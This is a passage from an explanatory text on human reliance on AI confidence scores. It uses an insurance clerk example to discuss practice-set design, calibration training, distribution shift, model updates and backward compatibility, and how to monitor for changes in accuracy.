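The researchers suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early in practice may have put people off relying on it, but the evidence for this is limited. People estimated that the AI was right on about six reviews in ten both before and after debugging, so they had underestimated it from the start. The changes in reliance also didn't differ reliably between the debugging groups and the comparison group, so tiredness could explain part of the drop. The experiment shows that people can spend a lot of effort finding an AI's errors without getting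 any better at using it.

### A practice set for the clerk

Suppose the clerk's office has room for 50 practice claims. For each one, she gives her own answer, sees the AI's answer and score, decides which to follow, and then sees the supervisor's ruling. These are three ways to choose the claims, with the number of right AI answers at each score:

| Practice set | Marked 60% | Marked 80% | Marked 100% | Overall accuracy |
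|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as real claims | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 64% |
| Extra high scores | 5 of 10 | 13 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 72% |
| Extra confident errors | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 56% |

The first set matches her future work but contains only one wrong answer that the AI marked 100%. The office should make sure to include that answer, because if it drew ten answers marked 100% at random, there would be a 35% chance that all ten were right, and she might conclude that a score of 100% meant certainty.

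In the second set, she sees two confident errors, and the accuracy at each score is still correct. The set's overall accuracy is too high because it has more high scores than her real work. The office can correct this by telling her the usual mix of scores, which gives the true overall accuracy: 0.4 × 50% + 0.4 × 65% + 0.2 × 90% = 64%.

The third set gives her five confident errors to study, but she would wrongly conclude from it that answers marked 100% were right half the time, no more often than those marked 60%. Her own reading is right on 70% of claims, so she would overrule the AI whenever they disagreed. She would then miss the four points of accuracy she could gain by following the AI on answers marked 100%.

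The general rule is that an office can safely over-represent a score but not an outcome. If it includes errors k times as often as they really occur, relative to right answers and at every score, the accuracy she sees in practice is:

$$\log\frac{a_{\text{practice}}}{1-a_{\text{practice}}}=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log k$$

Here a is the real accuracy at a given score. With twice as many errors, accuracies of 50%, 65% and 90% would look like 33%, 48% and 82%. In Li and Steyvers's model, this lowers baseline trust but does not change confidence sensitivity. Adding only confident errors, as in the third set, lowers both. In the debugging experiment, the odds of a right answer were 4 to 1 in the main sets and 1 to 1 during practice, so k was 4.

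Later experience could undo the damage. If the clerk learns by error correction with a learning rate of 0.1, her belief about answers marked 100% would rise from 50% to 70% after about seven rulings, or two days' work. But if she has stopped accepting these answers and sees rulings only on those she accepts, her belief may never recover.

The office still has good reasons to show her the AI's confident errors. They occur only about twice in 100 claims, they are easy to miss, and several may share a feature such as an unusual exclusion clause. The office could teach them separately, as a collection of known failures. It would need to tell her that it picked them because they were wrong, and that 90% of answers marked 100% are right. It would be sensible to do this after the 50 practice claims, because a run of confident mistakes can lower people's trust for a long time.

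Fifty claims are too few to show how accurate the AI is. By the sample-size formula, she would need about 33 answers marked 100% to tell that they are more reliable than her own reading, and about 675 marked 80% to tell that those are slightly less reliable than it. The office should calculate the AI's accuracy at each score from its full records and choose practice claims that match those rates. She can then learn the figures from the table and use the practice claims to see what the figures mean in her work.

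### Training people's confidence in themselves

Practising with an AI can also change how much people trust their own judgment. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, only one of the three displays, the classifier's cautious original probabilities, improved the novices' own calibration. The classifier was right on about 94% of blood-cell images, so the version adjusted to match its real accuracy showed mostly extreme probabilities, with more than 80% of them at most 10% or at least 90%.

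Among people who had seen the cautious display, expected calibration error fell by 4.6 percentage points. They seem to have picked up the AI's general caution. They became less sure overall, but no better than the other groups at telling which cells deserved more confidence. The display probably helped because novices start out far too sure of themselves. The same training might worsen the calibration of someone who was already underconfident.

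None of this shows that people learned how far to trust the AI's scores. They never had to decide whether to accept its answers, and the test measured only how well they judged cells without it. The display that improved their confidence in themselves also made the AI, which was 94% accurate, look much less reliable than it was. An office that trained clerks with such a display would have to tell them that it misrepresented the AI's reliability and give them accurate figures separately. The preprint likewise recommends keeping the AI's calibrated probability available and disclosing any version altered for teaching.

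### How long training lasts

Most of these experiments tested people soon after training. People were tested on 20 reviews right after the hotel-review tutorials, and on 20 photos right after the traffic-light lessons. The blood-cell novices finished everything in one session, usually in less than an hour. The cancer experiments also covered a short period, which He and colleagues list as a limitation. No result here shows that the effects of training in how to use an AI last even a week.

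The best sign that the effects of training could last comes from the calibration training of the 1980s, whose participants still seemed well calibrated three months to a year later. But they had answered hundreds of questions, and they were learning about their own confidence rather than an AI's. The clerk is also likely to forget exact figures sooner than a simple rule such as "follow the AI over your own reading only at 100%". An office could give her the table to keep beside her screen and have her repeat a few practice claims every month to check whether she still uses it.

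## When the meaning of the scores changes

The clerk may learn exactly how often her AI is right at each confidence score and still misread the scores a month later. Their meaning can change if the claims change, the developer replaces the model, or she starts using the AI for a different kind of work.

Suppose her office has an AI whose answers marked 90% have been right 90% of the time for a year. The insurer then starts selling a policy with new wording. The AI treats it like the old one and still marks its answers 90%, but it is right on only 40% of these claims. Once half the claims come under the new policy, 100 answers marked 90% look like this:

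| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Old wording | 90 of 100 right | 45 of 50 right |
| New wording | none | 20 of 50 right |
| Accuracy | 90% | 65% |

The display looks the same, with just as many 90% scores, but her best choice when she disagrees with one has reversed. Suppose her own reading is right on 70% of claims, independently of the AI. In those disagreements, the AI used to be right 79% of the time, so she did better to follow it. Now it is right 44% of the time, so she does better to follow her own reading.

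A table of accuracy by score can hide the change if it covers the AI's whole history. With 900 right answers out of 1,000 on record, another 100 answers at the new rate would lower the figure only to 87.7%. If she counted only answers from after the change, she would need about 16 to detect it, according to the earlier sample-size formula.

She would gain more by finding out which claims are affected. If she knows only that the AI's 90% answers are now right 65% of the time, her best option is to rely on her own reading, which is right on 70% of these claims. If she follows the AI on the old wording and her own reading on the new, she is right on 80%.

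Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of cases moves away from what the model learned from, but the right answer to any given case stays the same. Chiang and Yin studied how people rely on a model under these conditions in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021). A new model can do more damage, because it may suddenly change the accuracy behind every score while the claims look the same as before.

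### Fast learning and steady learning

If the clerk learns by error correction, her learning rate α determines how long the old belief lasts. With each outcome she keeps a fraction 1 − α of her belief and takes the rest from what she has just seen. After n outcomes, (1 − α)ⁿ of the gap between her old belief and the new accuracy remains on average. To find when 90% of the gap has gone, set this to 0.1 and solve for n:

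$$(1-\alpha)^n=0.1\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, this takes about 22 outcomes, and by then her belief has fallen from 90% to 67.5% on average. With a rate of 0.02, it takes about 114 outcomes.

The faster learner pays for her speed when nothing is changing. Let p be the AI's constant accuracy and s² the long-run variance of her belief. Her new belief is (1 − α) times the old one plus α times the outcome, whose variance is p(1 − p). The outcome is independent of the belief she held before it, so the two variances add up, and in the long run the total must stay the same from one outcome to the next:

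$$s^2=(1-\alpha)^2s^2+\alpha^2p(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\,p(1-p)}{2-\alpha}}$$

At an accuracy of 70%, the standard deviation is about 0.11 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.05 for a rate of 0.02.

Suppose the clerk refuses a claim only when she thinks the answer "not covered" is more than 75% likely to be right, as in the earlier example with unequal costs. She should stop following 90% answers after the change, and keep following them if there hasn't been one:

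| Learning rate | Outcomes until her average belief drops below 75% | Share of time below 75% by chance, if accuracy is still 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | about 3% |
| 0.02 | 46 | almost none |

The best rate depends on how often the AI changes. If its accuracy at this score jumps by d every N outcomes, slow learning adds about d²/(2αN) to her average squared error, and wandering adds about αp(1 − p)/2. The sum is smallest when:

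$$\alpha\approx\frac{d}{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}}$$

For an AI that alternates between 90% and 65%, that gives a rate of about 0.06 if it switches every 100 outcomes and 0.02 if it switches every 1,000, using the average of p(1 − p) at the two levels. The clerk can't calculate this rate on the job because she doesn't know when the next change will come or how large it will be.

### How people react to a change

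In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), Cade Massey and George Wu tested whether people adapt sensibly to such conditions. Participants saw a series of coloured balls drawn from one urn that might at some point be switched for another. They knew how likely a switch was and how much the urns' colour mixes differed, and they estimated the chance that the switch had already happened. They responded mainly to the balls they saw and too little to those two facts, a pattern Massey and Wu call system neglect. As a result, they overreacted when switches were rare and the urns were similar, and underreacted when switches were common and the urns were very different.

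The clerk could either overreact or underreact to errors by the same AI. The change raises the error rate for answers marked 90% from 10% to 35%, so a wrong answer at that score is 3.5 times as likely after the change as before it. Two in a row multiply the odds that a change has happened by about 12. If she had good reason to put the chance of a change at only 2% beforehand, she should now put it at 20%. If the developer had just released an update and she put the chance at 20% beforehand, she should now put it at 75%. If she says "fifty-fifty" in both cases, she has overreacted in the first and underreacted in the second.

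When an automated adviser's accuracy changes, people tend to be slow to adjust, as the students in the ship-identification experiments were. More recently, Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, studied people's decisions during and after a decline in accuracy. They had 131 people sort images into two categories, either two types of abstract shapes or real and fake pictures. Participants first did the task alone and then, in a later session, with advice from a simulated AI that showed no confidence scores. The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first three of nine 24-image blocks, then 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and 90% again in the last three. Participants got feedback only in the practice trials, so they had to judge the advice for themselves after that.

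Performance fell when the advice got worse and recovered when it improved. The paper measures performance with d′, which is 0 for someone who is guessing and rises as people get better at telling the categories apart. It was about 2.0 before the decline, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 afterwards, or roughly 84%, 75% and 84% correct for a person with no leaning towards either category. The bad blocks had no visible effect on performance once the advice was good again. Participants were using some judgment, since over the whole session they accepted 86% of right advice and 45% of wrong advice.

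It is unclear whether their trust rose or fell, because the paper's accounts conflict. According to the abstract, trust rose and distrust fell after the AI got worse. According to the results section and conclusion, trust fell and distrust rose. The signs in the regression tables match the abstract, although a fall in trust would be less surprising. In both accounts, the ratings had shifted by the end of the 45% block and then stayed near their new level, even though performance recovered. I wouldn't use the study as evidence for either direction until someone resolves the discrepancy.

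Ratings changed little after the first bad block, when accuracy had fallen only to 75%. Participants may have had too little evidence to detect the drop. Telling 75% from 90% takes about 41 known outcomes by the sample-size formula, and they had seen only 24 pieces of advice at the lower rate, without any outcomes.

### Updates that move the errors

An update that makes an AI more accurate can make its users less successful. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a game in which online workers inspected box-like objects. An AI called Marvin recommended labeling each one "defective" or "not defective". The true labels were random, so nobody could learn to do the task without help. But Marvin's errors depended on visible features. For example, it might be wrong on all blue squares, and workers could discover this from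 the result after each decision.

Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead request a computed answer, which was always correct but earned nothing. Marvin's recommendations were 80% accurate at first, so a worker who accepted all of them would break even. The paper describes no confidence score, and workers had to learn which objects Marvin's recommendations were unreliable for.

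Each worker labelled 150 objects. Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers the kind of object it got wrong stayed the same. For others it narrowed, say from blue squares to small blue squares, which made no old right answer wrong. A further group got an update with errors on new kinds of object. These payoffs show what was at stake, if the new errors fell entirely outside the old ones:

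| Marvin's errors | Earnings per object, old rule | Earnings per object, new rule learned |
|---|---|---|
| No update: 20% of objects, all blue squares | 3.2¢ | 3.2¢ |
| 15% of objects, all blue squares | 3.2¢ | 3.4¢ |
| 15% of objects, none of them blue squares | 0.2¢ | 3.4¢ |

In the last row, a worker who had learned nothing and accepted every recommendation would now earn 1 cent per object, more than a worker who kept avoiding blue squares.

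Workers whose update introduced new errors did worse than workers whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn when Marvin was wrong. Workers whose update only removed errors did better. Both updates replaced a two-feature rule with a three-feature rule, so the rule's complexity can't explain the difference between these two groups. It might explain part of the gap between the new-error group and the workers with no update, whose rule still had two features.

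Bansal and colleagues also measured how often ordinary retraining breaks old right answers. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

$$C=\frac{\text{cases right before and after}}{\text{cases right before}}$$

Researchers trained two types of model for each of three tasks, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The tasks were predicting reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The share of the old model's right answers that the new model also got right ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the new model got 60% of those answers wrong, although AUROC had risen from 0.68 to 0.77.

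An updated model that gets 60% of the old model's right answers wrong can be more accurate overall only if the old model was right less than 62.5% of the time. AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases, so it can improve while accuracy falls. This case shows that retraining can turn many right answers wrong, but it may not be an example of the more accurate update that the game simulated.

### Carrying a belief to another task

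The meaning of the scores can change even if the AI stays the same, for example when the clerk moves from checking claims to spotting forged receipts. What she learned about the scores while checking claims may still shape what she expects from them in the new task.

The best evidence on this comes from a preregistered experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, although the AI in it didn't give confidence scores. The experiment had 240 participants and 7,200 trials, and Biswas and colleagues later reanalysed the data for sudden changes in belief. The simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Participants did the three tasks in random order. Before each task and after each trial, they stated how likely the AI was to be right.

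People carried over part of their belief about the AI from one task to the next. A final belief 10 points higher on one task went with a starting belief about 3 points higher on the next, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. So if one person finished grammar thinking the AI was right 40% of the time, and another finished the image questions thinking it was right 80% of the time, they would begin travel planning about 12 points apart. People also took some account of the task. Relative to their final beliefs on the previous task, their starting beliefs were 7 to 9 points more favourable for travel and images than for grammar.

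Some of the link may come from people who rate every AI highly. Starting beliefs were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. The analysis allows for differences between people, but it estimates them from only two changes of task per person. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted starting beliefs when the analysis left out people's stated beliefs, which is better evidence that beliefs carry over between tasks. The first task was chosen at random, so a person's general optimism can't explain that result. But the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of subject, because the AI was always bad at grammar and good at images.

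I think the paper is too strict in treating a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard and any carry-over as an error. An AI that does badly on one task may well come from a weaker developer or an older generation, and a user with no other information would be right to expect somewhat less of it on other tasks. How much less depends on how strongly accuracy on the two tasks is correlated across real systems. The experiment fixed the accuracies by design, so it can't show whether a carry-over of 3 points in 10 is too much.

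People may also apply their beliefs about one AI to others. The paper describes work by Richardson and colleagues in which one poorly performing algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Manoli and colleagues found that people who saw one AI behave harmfully became warier of AIs in general. Seeing a person behave the same way had a smaller effect on their wariness of people in general.

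The closest result from a study that displayed confidence scores comes from Dhuliawala and colleagues. When the AI made confident mistakes on only one type of question, either trivia or mathematics, participants became warier of it on both. The study mixed the two types in a single session, so it did not test whether wariness carries over from one job to the next.

A learned cut-off could be especially harmful in a new setting. On average, participants who had learned to adjust for the overconfidence of Li and Steyvers's AI would accept only answers marked above about 66%. If they had switched directly to the AI with the standard pattern and kept that cut-off, they would have rejected its answers marked 60%, even though 96% of those were right.

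### Keeping the clerk's knowledge current

The easiest remedy is to announce the change. Even the date alone helps, because the clerk then knows which outcomes to ignore. She can drop her old belief and take a plain average of the outcomes since the update, which means a learning rate of 1 for the first outcome, one half for the second, one third for the third and so on. If the new accuracy is 65%, her estimate has a standard deviation of about 10 points after 22 outcomes and 5 points after 100. With an announcement, she avoids the trade-off between speed and stability because she doesn't have to be ready for a change at any moment.

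It is less clear what else the announcement should include, and none of these experiments tested an announcement directly. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), the study by Yin and others mentioned earlier, found that laypeople's trust depended on both the accuracy they read about and the accuracy they observed, and that what they observed could change the effect of the stated figure. An overall figure would have been little use in the Marvin game, because "now 85% accurate" was true both of updates that helped and of updates that hurt. Workers needed to know which objects the updated system got wrong.

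A general warning does no better. Peters and Scharlau told about half their participants beforehand to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. These people benefited slightly less from right advice than the others, and wrong advice did not reliably hurt them less. The warning came before the AI got worse and didn't say when or where it would, so a notice on the day of an update might still work better.

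Developers can also try to keep old right answers right. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. If L is the usual loss, which grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability, the new loss is:

$$L_c=L+\lambda_c\,D$$

D is the same loss counted only on cases the old model got right, so it adds a penalty for mistakes on those cases, and λ_c sets the size of that penalty. In the paper's simulations, developers could increase compatibility a good deal before performance dropped noticeably, but very high compatibility hurt performance. The paper tests this method on data and separately tests how compatible updates affect people, but the people in its experiments did not use a model retrained this way.

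An update only has to preserve the right answers that a given user would have accepted, so *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to each user. In one comparison of eight versions, five improved the balance between compatibility and accuracy on average and three worsened it.

A new model could give the same answers as the old one but raise every score by ten points. Its compatibility would be perfect, but the clerk's cut-off would be wrong. To prevent this, the developer can rescale the new scores so that each one matches the same accuracy as before. In the example with the new policy, the display would show 65% where it now shows 90%, and a clerk used to accurate scores could carry on as usual. Rescaling also requires recent outcomes, about 350 to estimate an accuracy of 65% to within five points either way, but the developer or the office can pool them across all users.

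Rescaling every 90% score to 65% would still not help the clerk tell the old wording, where the AI is right 90% of the time, from the new wording, where it is right 40% of the time. To distinguish the two, the rescaling has to take the type of policy into account.

Making scores accurate can also conflict with keeping their meaning fixed. The clerk's original AI is right on 65% of the answers it marks 80%. She has learned this, so when she disagrees with one of those answers, she follows her own reading, which is right 70% of the time. Suppose an update makes the scores perfectly calibrated, so that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. The AI is now right in 63% of these disagreements, but she keeps overruling it. The developer should still make the correction if new users would take the scores at face value, but it would then have to tell experienced users that they should no longer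 discount the scores.

Another approach is to show when a case is unlike those the model learned from. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health* tested such a display with images, sounds and motion data. The 2021 paper calls its number a confidence score, but it reflects how far an input has shifted from the training data, not the chance that an answer is right. People rated the models as more trustworthy when they saw the score. They also learned to pick out inputs familiar to the model themselves. The overlap between their choices and the high-scoring inputs, as a share of everything in either set, was 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for motion. A clerk with such a display might notice that claims under the new policy were unfamiliar to the AI before she saw any rulings on them. However, higher ratings of trustworthiness don't show that people made better decisions.

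When nobody knows that the meaning of the scores has changed, no display can replace fresh outcomes. The supervisor could check answers marked 90% in batches of 20 and raise an alarm if five or more in a batch are wrong. While accuracy stays at 90%, about 4% of batches will set off a false alarm, or roughly one every twelve weeks if he checks eight such answers a day. If accuracy falls to 65%, the next full batch has an 88% chance of raising the alarm. If it falls only to 80%, the chance is 37% per batch, so he would also need to keep a running count of errors over the last few batches. He should choose the answers at random, including ones the clerk rejected, or she may never find out that a later update has repaired the scores.
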